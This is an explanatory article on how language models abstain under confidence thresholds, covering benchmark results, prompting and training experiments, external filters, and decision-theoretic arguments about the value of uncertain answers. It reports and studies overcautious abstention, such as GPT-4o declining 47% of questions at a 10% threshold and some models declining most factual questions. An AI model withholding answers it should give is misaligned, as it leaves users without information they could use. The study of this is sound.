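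TruthRL was about as good as the threshold at choosing when to abstain. About 84% of its abstentions were on questions that the original model got wrong, compared with about 85% of the threshold's. TruthRL did better overall because it had also taught the models to answer more questions correctly. When confidence was measured more crudely, by the average probability of the words in the answer, the threshold's figure was only 59%, which would have made TruthRL seem much better at abstaining than it was.

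Another method, R-Tuning, trains models on examples labelled "I don't know". When both answered the same share of questions, models trained this way were wrong 29.0% of the time, compared with 23.6% for the original models with a confidence threshold. Reporting only how many false statements R-Tuning prevented could easily have hidden this difference.

Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest training a model only to answer correctly, then applying a confidence threshold. When a probe supplied the confidence, this method beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, though only by an average of 1.5 percentage points. A developer can also change the threshold at any time, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining usually changed its coverage by less than 5 points.

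The accuracy training sometimes made the models' own confidence signals worse, especially for a Llama model. The curve of errors against coverage still improved in 28 of 36 cases because the models got more answers right. Refitting the probe after training largely preserved its discrimination. It is unknown whether these results hold for the much larger models that people use every day.

### Where frontier models stood in late 2026

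*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that tests both how much a model knows and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The current version has 3,000 questions, and the company publishes three figures for each model, defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
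- Net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining costs nothing.
- Hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partially or not at all.

Different models lead on accuracy, net score and hallucination rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Fable 5.1 at 46. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

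The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, not among all its answers. Carbon's rate of 11% and its net score together imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and gives no full answer to the rest. About 93% of its full answers are therefore right. Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and, since its net score is 46, about 22% wrong, so about 76% of its full answers are right. Its hallucination rate is about 69%, or 22 of the 32 questions in every hundred that it doesn't get right.

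Under this definition, a model can get a worse hallucination rate by becoming more useful and no less truthful. If Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of abstaining, its wrong answers would be 22 out of 31 rather than 22 out of 32, and its hallucination rate would rise to 71%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy makes up 10% of the main index the company uses to rank models, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. For Fable 5.1, the effects of the extra correct answer on these two parts of the index would roughly cancel out.

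Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice if an error does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about one-third. If an error does more harm than that, Carbon is better. Argon is even more cautious. It has a hallucination rate of 4% and isn't among the top three on net score, so it gets at most about 49% of the questions right.

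Net scores have risen a lot since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, when frontier models scored only slightly above 0. The company has since made the benchmark harder by removing questions that had become too easy. But a model can raise its net score by knowing more, by discriminating better, or by choosing a threshold closer to 0.5. Yona and colleagues argue that most earlier progress on factual questions came from models knowing more. We can't tell from the published figures whether this is still true, because the models answer such different shares of the questions.

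Models vary widely in how many questions they answer on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions from Google. Google scores models by F1, while the research organisation Epoch AI runs the same questions and reports plain accuracy. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* records that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Plain accuracy may therefore greatly understate how much the Claude models know.

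In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was "a guessing game" with no penalty for being wrong, and retired the scores it had measured without this instruction. The models it retested had declined an average of 15% of questions before the change, and declined under 1% after it. Epoch AI's scores now compare what models know when they answer nearly every question, and no longer reflect how well they abstain.

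Asking a model the same questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to guess, could measure how many correct answers its caution withholds. Haiku 4.5 declined about 820 of the 1,000 questions. If it got 200 of those right when told to guess, its usual caution would withhold 200 correct answers to avoid about 620 wrong ones.

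## Do language models follow a stated confidence threshold?

Instructions about guessing can change how often a model answers. The models that Epoch AI retested almost stopped declining questions once the prompt called the test a guessing game. But that instruction amounts to a threshold of zero, which a model can follow by answering everything. To follow an instruction such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident", it has to answer some questions and decline others.

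Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, names three things this requires:

- Abstaining is one of the replies open to the model.
- The model compares the threshold with a probability that its answer is correct.
- It has a usable estimate of that probability, and uses it.

Suppose the assistant is 40% confident in "Varga" and the threshold is 75%. It fails the first requirement if it treats every question as a demand for a name. It fails the second if it takes "75%" as a general request for caution and would abstain just as often at 50% or 90%. It fails the third if its estimate for Varga is an inflated 95%, or if its estimate is good but doesn't affect its reply.

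Researchers can't observe a model's confidence directly, so they look for behaviour that the rule forbids. If a model follows the rule and its confidence doesn't depend on the threshold, it will never answer more questions when the threshold rises, and it will never answer a question at 0.9 that it declined at 0.5. If its confidence is also calibrated, more than 75% of its answers at a threshold of 0.75 will be right.

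### Does confidence affect abstention at all?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied this in four phases. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first phase, a model had to pick one. They measured its confidence as the probability it gave that option, rescaled to fit its success rate on another 1,000 questions. In the second phase, they added a fifth option for abstaining and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

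GPT-4o got 637 questions right and 363 wrong in the first phase. In the second phase, it got 300 right and 134 wrong, and abstained on 566. It gave 337 fewer correct answers and 229 fewer wrong ones, and its accuracy on answered questions rose only from 64% to 69%.

GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase still predicted which questions it would decline in the second. The effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its subject and wording, or how easily the facts could be found on Wikipedia. Without a stated threshold, GPT-4o was much more cautious than Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%, while for Gemma that point was about 38% under the same prompt.

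In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it. They picked 25 questions on which Gemma was much more confident in its answer than in abstaining, and 25 on which the gap was small. They took the difference between Gemma's average internal states in the two groups, and added or subtracted it while the model processed 500 other questions. Without this change, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. It abstained on 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

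This is strong evidence that an internal signal related to confidence controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the signal is confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups partly by how much probability Gemma gave to abstaining, so their intervention may also have pushed the model directly towards or away from the fifth option. Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence between the answers and abstaining, but that measure also includes the probability of abstaining, so it can't rule out this direct effect.

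A model can also base its decision to abstain on a poor estimate of whether it is right. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues tested, the confidence a model stated in words helped predict whether it abstained, even after controlling for the probabilities it gave the answer options. Yet stated confidence was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. Some of what makes these models abstain is therefore only weakly related to whether they are right.

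### GPT-4o at a threshold of 10%

In the fourth phase, the prompt included a confidence threshold, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The model's instructions were to rate its confidence silently, answer if the rating was above the threshold, and otherwise choose option 5 to ask an all-knowing model for help. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose.

However, the models didn't switch from answering to abstaining where the rule says they should. Kumaran and colleagues estimated the threshold at which each model, when 80% confident, was equally likely to do either:

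| Model | Switching point at 80% confidence |
|---|---|
| A model that follows the rule | 80% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 46% |

DeepSeek's switching point was close to the right one, but its behaviour changed very gradually around that point. By the same estimates, with a threshold of 40%, DeepSeek would still abstain nearly 30% of the time when it was 80% confident.

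GPT-4o was far too cautious. Moon reports that it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. It should have answered all of them, because someone who knows that one of four options is correct must be at least 25% confident in the most likely one.

Gemma's results depended on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. That was reasonable for studying how Gemma abstains when it does, but it means that Gemma's curve shows its results with the best of 20 prompts. They also left out a Llama model with 70 billion parameters because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase.

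### Frontier models below zero

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* (2026), a later version of their preprint. They gave four frontier models from 2025 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with a stated threshold. This time, they gave partial credit of *t* for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors.

The models abstained more as *t* rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a program that always abstains. The table gives their average scores per question as Moon quotes them, on the equivalent scale that deducts points for errors, where always abstaining scores 0. Each score also limits the share of the model's answers that can have been right.

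| Model | Score at 0.75 | Accuracy at most | Score at 0.9 | Accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | 74% | −1.50 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | 67% | −1.34 | 77% |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | 71% | −1.19 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | 70% | −1.01 | 80% |

The limits on accuracy follow from the scoring. At a threshold of 0.9, an error loses 9 points, so a model that answers every question with accuracy *a* scores *a* − 9(1 − *a*), or 10*a* − 9, on average. If such a model scores −1.50, its accuracy is 75%. If a model with that score skipped some questions, its answers averaged less than −1.50, so its accuracy on them was below 75%.

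When prompted to answer only if they were at least 90% likely to be right, these models got at least a fifth of their answers wrong. They responded to the threshold, but still answered many questions they should have declined. At low thresholds, GPT-4o did the opposite and declined questions it should have answered.

All four models now have successors, which may do better. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 93% of its full answers right on AA-Omniscience, so it's evidently much more selective. But that result comes from a single scoring rule, and a model could achieve it with one fixed level of caution. It doesn't show that Carbon would answer more questions at a threshold of 0.5 than at 0.99.

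### One added line

Moon, an independent researcher, tested much smaller models whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. The main experiment covers 12 of these versions, called checkpoints, from four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints answered short factual questions, half from the TriviaQA dataset and half from PopQA, under the original wording of Kalai and colleagues' rule. In some runs, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

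The table shows how often models abstained on the same 500 questions. The last three rows show larger or unrelated open models that Moon tested for comparison.

| | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 checkpoints, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| 12 checkpoints, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, with the line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
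| Phi-4 (14B), with the line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B, with the line | 30% | 50% | 49% | 50% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The increase from 20% to 91% therefore doesn't show that the line taught the models to follow the rule. The line gave them a way to abstain, which is only the first requirement for following the rule, and how often they used it hardly varied with the threshold.

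Abstention in the 12 checkpoints couldn't rise much from 93%, but the last three models in the table had plenty of room, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, when it should have risen.

The same problem appears on individual questions. Without the line, no fixed level of confidence could explain a model's decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions. For example, a model might abstain at a threshold of 0.5 but answer at 0.9. For one version of OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the figure was 40%. Moon allows that stating a threshold might change a model's confidence, or that some reversals might be noise, but neither possibility helps a user who sets a threshold.

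With the added line, the models may have been following the threshold. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, and would have got only 32% of those right if forced to answer. If its confidence was below 50% on every one of them, it followed the rule and the fault lies in its confidence estimates. With a filter based on P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, the 12 checkpoints could on average have answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy.

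Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold's value did. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained 24% of the time when Moon stated the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% of the time under two paraphrases. They abstained 55% of the time when the prompt invited them to say "I don't know" without giving a threshold.

### Abstaining often and abstaining well

Without the added line, all 12 checkpoints scored lower at a threshold of 0.75 than they would have by always abstaining. This was true of both OLMo 3's versions, which abstained on 48% to 70% of the questions, and those of Tulu 3, another open model, which abstained on only 5% or 6%.

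OLMo 3 abstained on 88% of 200 harder questions from SimpleQA Verified and answered the other 24 incorrectly.

A 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 did much better. At a threshold of 0.75, it scored 0.33 points per question more than it would have by always abstaining, and it declined 36% of the questions. But it also declined 40% at a threshold of 0.5 and 37% at 0.9. It was evidently good at choosing which questions to decline, and its usual abstention rate happened to suit a threshold of 0.75. So neither a good score at one threshold nor frequent abstention proves that a model is following the threshold.

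### What if the model is told how likely it is to be right?

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no good estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. To test this, Moon showed a model one of its own answers, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare the probability with the threshold.

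If the stated probability is 70%, a model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. If it is 95%, the model should answer at both. Moon measured how much more the tendency to answer fell as the threshold rose in cases like the 70% one than in cases like the 95% one. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

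This measure is harsh on models that respond gradually, so it also helps to look at where they switched between abstaining and answering. The finished version of OLMo 3 was equally likely to do either at a stated probability of 55% when the threshold was 50%, and at 68% when the threshold was 90%. Its switching point moved in the right direction, but only about a third as far as the threshold did. Two of the other models gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the probability stated in the prompt, so their results don't cleanly test whether they can compare two numbers.

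The average score rose to 0.18 when the prompt mentioned only "a quiz question" and a candidate answer, without showing either. So some models can partly make the comparison in the abstract, but they do it much less well when the prompt includes a real answer.

Two of the larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, came closer, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 with real questions and answers, though on only 20 questions. Both could apply a threshold to a probability given in the prompt, but when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

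### Why the experiments disagree

Three other experiments add to the disagreement. They stated rewards and penalties, and Moon summarises all three.

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), Wu, Tam and colleagues gave frontier models multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. The models refused more often as the penalty grew, but their choices did not maximize their score. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

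Wang, Zhou and colleagues also varied the penalty for errors in RiskEval, a test they introduced in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026). The models hardly changed how often they abstained. Scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold themselves to the models' stated confidence.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied both the reward for abstaining and the penalty for errors, and found that the reward had much more influence on which questions models answered. This seems to conflict with Moon's results. In Kalai and colleagues' rule, the threshold is the reward for abstaining, and Moon found that raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 did almost nothing. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. That would fit both results, but no experiment has tested it directly.

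Model size and quality probably explain part of the conflict. Under the same rule, Kalai and colleagues' frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, while the four finished small models showed no detectable increase between 0.75 and 0.9 on similar questions. In three families of open models, the larger model also responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability. But size alone isn't enough. With the added line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rates of two 32-billion-parameter models by less than one point, and Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, barely responded to the threshold until the researchers reworded the prompt.

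The prompts also differed in how much the model had to work out for itself. Kumaran and colleagues spelled out the steps (rate your confidence, compare it with the threshold, then answer or choose option 5). Kalai and colleagues' rule is a short note after the question and leaves those steps to the model. If a prompt states only a penalty, the model must also work out the threshold. Wu, Tam and colleagues found that splitting up the task helped, which suggests that these differences matter. If so, the most promising prompt would give the threshold as a percentage, specify the reply to use when abstaining and ask for a confidence estimate first. Nobody seems to have compared all these features in the same frontier models, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

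### Training a model to follow the number

If prompting isn't enough, developers can train a model on examples with different thresholds. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), aiming for the behavioral calibration that Vempala describes. According to Moon, training with the threshold in the prompt left the model's decisions insensitive to it. Applying a threshold to the model's confidence afterwards worked better.

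Moon also reports a more encouraging result from *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025). A single model trained to handle several penalties responded only weakly to them, but separate models trained for one penalty each did better than an external filter when penalties were high. Training can therefore produce a suitable level of caution, but it seems harder to train a model to change its caution on request.

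Terven and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in four ways, each with three random starting points. They used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in training and tested the trained models at 0.65 and 0.85. To check whether matching the reward to the stated threshold made a difference, one of the four methods showed the model varying thresholds but always scored it as if the threshold were 0.75. None of the changes gave consistent gains. The training used only 504 questions and a single machine, so larger runs might succeed.

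Moon trained OLMo 3 by imitation instead of with rewards, using 2,276 examples from TriviaQA. At each threshold, the model learned to answer if its recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold and otherwise to say "I don't know". Moon trained one version with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and a second with 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the share of test questions that each version answered, with trained thresholds in bold. The last column gives the share that would have been answered by following the P(True) rule exactly.

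| Threshold | Trained on two | Trained on four | P(True) rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | **64%** | 68% |
| 0.5 | **31%** | **27%** | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | **0%** | **0%** | 1% |

The first version answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, although a lower threshold should allow more answers. It seems to have learned what to do at 0.5 and 0.9 without learning that the numbers lie on a scale. Its training may have made this likely, because only about 3% of the examples at 0.9 called for an answer. A model could get nearly all of those examples right by abstaining whenever it saw "90%".

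The second version behaved much more like a model following a threshold. It answered fewer questions at each higher threshold in the table, and it scored better than always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, which it hadn't seen in training, but no better at 0.75. It also failed a test that Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its decisions at new thresholds matched the P(True) rule for that threshold no more closely than the rules for neighbouring ones. That test measures how well the model copied its teacher, so failing it is less serious than failing to respond to the threshold. But the second version was also trained on more examples, and only once, so it's too early to credit the extra thresholds for the improvement.

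More worryingly, when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, both versions answered about 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75. Users often add instructions like this. A developer who tested only the original prompt would have thought the model was very cautious.

Training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. After training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model was tested at 0.75, where it scored 0.088 points per question above always abstaining. The original model scored 0.054 below. About 29% of the training examples at 0.9 called for an answer, so the model had more to learn from. This was also a single run, on 500 questions.

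### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can instead let the model answer every question and use a separate filter to apply the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never increase the number of answers that pass the filter, regardless of the prompt. But the accuracy of those answers still depends on the confidence estimates.

Moon compared such a filter with the "I abstain" line for the 12 checkpoints, using P(True) recalibrated on marked answers to the same kinds of question:

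| Threshold | "I abstain" line: answered | Accuracy | Filter: answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter was clearly better than the line. On the scale where abstaining earns *t*, it scored 0.092 points per question more than always abstaining, compared with 0.025 for the line. The filter's answers were less accurate, but they were right 71% of the time, which is enough to make answering worthwhile at 0.5. Most of the gain probably came from answering more questions, since Moon found no clear difference in how well the two chose which questions to answer when both answered the same number. At 0.75 the two were too close to separate, and at 0.9 neither was much better or worse than always abstaining.

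The P(True) figures had to be recalibrated, because filtering on the raw figures at a threshold of 0.75 scored well below always abstaining. For OLMo 3, a filter fitted on 100 marked answers also scored worse than always abstaining at that threshold, while one fitted on 200 scored slightly better.

The filter failed when the questions changed. Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. At a threshold of 0.75 it released answers to 29% of the questions, and its score implies that only about 52% of those answers were right, well short of 75%. When Moon fitted it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the filter was too cautious and lost some correct answers, but it was still well ahead of the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. P(True) ranked the answers in the same order whichever set Moon used for fitting. The errors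 came from the conversion of P(True) to a probability of being correct, which no longer held for the new questions.

Terven and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to predict, from a question and an answer, whether the answer was right. They trained it on four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with all 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. They then compared this selector with a filter based on the original model's P(True), using the same answers and thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 for both.

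The selector raised average coverage on new TriviaQA questions from the original filter's 20.2% to 30.9%, and cut the share of wrong answers among those released from 23.0% to 14.5%. Out of 100 questions, the filter released about 16 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, while the selector released about 26 correct and between 4 and 5 wrong. Moving the filter's threshold couldn't have produced this gain, so it came from better discrimination between correct and wrong answers.

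The selector was less successful on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. It still did better than the P(True) filter, but averaged over the two thresholds, both scored lower than always abstaining would have. Terven and colleagues fitted all the probabilities on TriviaQA and didn't refit them for NQ-Open, so the low scores may reflect the same problem that Moon found. The marking may also have made the results look somewhat worse than they were, because it accepted only exact matches to a list of answers and could reject a correct answer worded differently.

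### How far to trust the number

The confidence threshold stated in a prompt has no reliable effect on small open models. Telling them what to reply when they abstain makes most of them abstain far more often, which may be useful if errors have serious consequences. But they behave much the same whether the stated threshold is 50% or 90%, and a small change elsewhere in the prompt can remove the added caution entirely.

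Raising the stated confidence threshold made the frontier models of 2025 abstain more often, so it could be used as a rough control over their caution. But at a stated threshold of 90%, at least one in five of their answers was wrong, so the threshold didn't guarantee that level of accuracy. It is unknown whether the accuracy of late-2026 models meets the stated threshold. The experiments on small models are poor evidence either way, because small models and the 2025 frontier models already differed in whether they responded to the threshold at all.

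Anyone who needs a particular level of accuracy should therefore test the model on a few hundred marked questions like those users will ask. If accuracy falls short at the stated threshold, an external filter fitted to those questions is the safer choice for both groups of models. The developer will need to mark new answers when the subject changes, because a filter that achieves the required accuracy on trivia may not achieve it on questions about film directors as obscure as Varga.

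## When is a low-confidence answer worth having?

A developer who withholds every answer below 75% confidence decides for all users that those answers aren't worth having. Someone who asks about the obscure film never sees the name "Varga", although it has a 40% chance of being right. Whether that is a loss depends on what they could have done with the name.

In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked the more basic question of why a bettor should prefer an estimate based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes his example of two estimates of a horse's chances, one based only on its jockey and the other on many other facts as well. Each can be correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer in 1967 by proving that, for an ideal reasoner, getting free information before a decision never lowers the expected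 value of the best choice. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

### Why free information can't hurt an ideal reasoner

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain the theorem with a bet on a horse called Red Rum. A bettor can stake $1 to win $1, or not bet. Before deciding, she can listen to a tipster for free.

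Suppose she gives Red Rum a 40% chance. A bet would lose her 20 cents on average, so without the tip she doesn't bet. Now suppose the tipster forecasts a win half the time, and she thinks Red Rum has a 60% chance when he does and 20% when he doesn't. She will bet only if he forecasts a win, and that bet gains her 20 cents on average. Since he forecasts a win half the time, the tip is worth 10 cents to her.

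A worse tipster might move her confidence only to 45% or 35%. She wouldn't bet in either case, so his tips would neither help nor harm her. Even the better tipster will sometimes mislead her, because she will lose four in ten of the bets she makes on his advice. The theorem implies only that, beforehand, she should expect listening to a tipster to be at least as good on average as ignoring him.

The proof depends on the fact that she can always ignore what she learns. Whatever the news is, the best act in light of it is at least as good as the act she would have chosen without it. This is still true when we average over all the news she might get. If g(*a*, *e*) is the expected value of act *a* after news *e*, multiplied by the probability of that news, then

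sum over *e* of [max over *a* of g(*a*, *e*)] ≥ max over *a* of [sum over *e* of g(*a*, *e*)]

On the left, she picks the best act for each piece of news, while on the right she picks one act and keeps to it. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxes, where choosing the best regime for each American state raises at least as much total income as choosing one regime for the whole country. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the news, as with the worse tipster.

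Good's theorem also covers an answer such as "Varga, 40%", which doesn't make anything certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to people who revise their beliefs on uncertain information. *The Value of Knowledge* (Skyrms) shows that the main requirement is for a person to trust the confidence she will have after getting the news. Supposing she will end up 40% confident of something, she should be 40% confident of it now. A user who adopts an assistant's figures meets this condition only if she expects the assistant to be calibrated.

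Skyrms also points out some easily missed assumptions in Good's proof. One is that getting the information doesn't change the facts. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. The proof also assumes that the person is certain she will revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Someone who learns the truth and then compulsively picks the worst option could be better off not knowing.

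According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), the guarantee fails in strategic situations where actions alter the probabilities of the relevant facts. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver might gain from putting on a blindfold if the other driver sees it and swerves.

Ahmed and Salow argue that free information can do harm even without such complications. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring numbers. If it points to 53, the viewer can't rule out 52 or 54, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even. She then pays 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is even, and loses. The same happens at every position, so she would do better not to look.

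One could object that she should work out that the hand is at the middle number of the three. Ahmed and Salow reply that she can't tell exactly which three numbers her evidence leaves open, though philosophers disagree about whether evidence can work like that. Either way, the problem doesn't seem to arise for a written "40%", because the reader can see the exact figure.

### One adviser and three users

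Hosiasson had a photographer in mind who must decide whether to travel to a country town for pictures that need fine weather. His decision depends on the probability of rain, but also on what he would gain from a fine day and lose on a wet one. Weather forecasters use a simple version of this calculation, the cost–loss model. A user can pay a cost C to protect against some harm, or do nothing and lose L if the harm occurs. If the probability of harm is *q*, doing nothing costs *q* × L on average, so it is better to protect when

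*q* > C / L

Like the threshold for answering, the threshold at which an answer is worth having depends on the stakes, in this case those of the person who has to act. The forecaster may know nothing about them.

Suppose some harm occurs in 10% of cases and costs 100 each time. A calibrated adviser puts the risk at 40% in a fifth of cases and at 2.5% in the rest. The table shows what three users expect to lose per case, including what they spend on protection.

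| Cost of protection | Protect if the risk is above | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 20% | 10 | 6 |
| 50 | 50% | 10 | 10 |

Without the advice, a user whose protection costs 20 never protects, because the risk is only 10%, and she expects to lose 10. With it, she protects in a fifth of cases, which costs 4 on average, and harm in the other cases costs another 2 on average, for a total of 6. A user whose protection costs 5 always protects without the advice. The low figure saves him that expense in four cases out of five. A user whose protection costs 50 never protects, even with the advice, because a 40% risk is still below his threshold.

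Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, compares such gains with the gain from perfect forecasts. With perfect forecasts, the user whose protection costs 20 would pay for it only when harm was coming, and her expected loss would be 2. The advice reduces her expected loss from 10 to 6, half of the greatest possible improvement, even though the adviser never thinks harm is more likely than not.

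One warning threshold can't suit users whose protection costs differ this much. If the adviser warns users only when the risk is above 50% and otherwise stays silent, it never gives a warning, so the users whose protection costs 5 and 20 gain nothing from the advice. Lowering the threshold to 30% helps them, but if the user whose protection costs 50 obeys every warning, he spends 10 on protection and still loses 2 from harm. His total loss of 12 is more than he would lose with no advice.

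A threshold of 50% would be a poor choice for many users of weather forecasts. Richardson lists estimates from earlier studies of C/L, the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss they would prevent: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. An orchard owner with a ratio of 0.05 should protect the crop when the risk of damaging weather is 6%. Richardson concludes that nobody can choose a suitable threshold without knowing the user's ratio, and recommends giving users calibrated probabilities so that each can apply their own threshold.

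In the winter of 2001–02, the European weather centre ECMWF forecast rain five days ahead both as a yes-or-no answer and as a probability. The yes-or-no forecasts had no value for users with a cost–loss ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6, while the probabilities helped a much wider range of users. The meteorologist Allan Murphy had shown in 1977 that fully reliable probabilities are more valuable than yes-or-no forecasts at every cost–loss ratio. Even so, they are sometimes no better than knowing the base rate, as with the user whose protection costs 50.

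### What a user can learn from silence

Users can also learn from the adviser's silence. If they know that it warns them only when the risk is above 30%, and know its usual risk estimates, they can infer a 40% risk from a warning and a 2.5% risk from silence. They then lose nothing by not seeing the numbers. The user whose protection costs 50 would rightly ignore the warnings.

But this works only because the adviser has two levels of confidence. Suppose another adviser puts the risk at 70% in a tenth of cases, at 10% in three-tenths and at zero in the rest. The average risk is still 10%. The table gives each user's expected loss, assuming users know the adviser's rule and draw the right conclusions from both warnings and silence.

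| Cost of protection | No advice | Warns above 50% | Warns above 5% | States the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

With a 50% threshold, users get no warning whether the risk is 10% or zero. The user whose protection costs 5 would like to protect when the risk is 10%, but can't tell when that is. With a 5% threshold, users get the same warning whether the risk is 10% or 70%, which is bad for the other two users. Only stating the risk gives every user the best result.

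When an assistant says "I don't know" to a question about a film, the user can't recover the name it withheld, even if she fully understands its rule for when to answer. She also can't tell whether the assistant was 40% confident in that name or only 2%, which is close to having no idea.

Users rarely know a model's rule for abstaining, and that rule may change. Moon's experiments showed that asking for a short reply can make a model answer questions it would otherwise have declined. So when a model declines to answer, the user can't tell whether it has no good candidate or the prompt made it more cautious.

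### Where the theorem stops

The theorem doesn't imply that an assistant should show every answer it can think of. Torsell reports that Good said his result justified using information "provided that the cost is negligible". Ahmed and Salow count information as "free" only if getting it takes no money or time and means missing no other opportunities. A list of twenty names, each with a 2% chance of being right, takes time to read and far longer to check. It might also distract the user from a better source.

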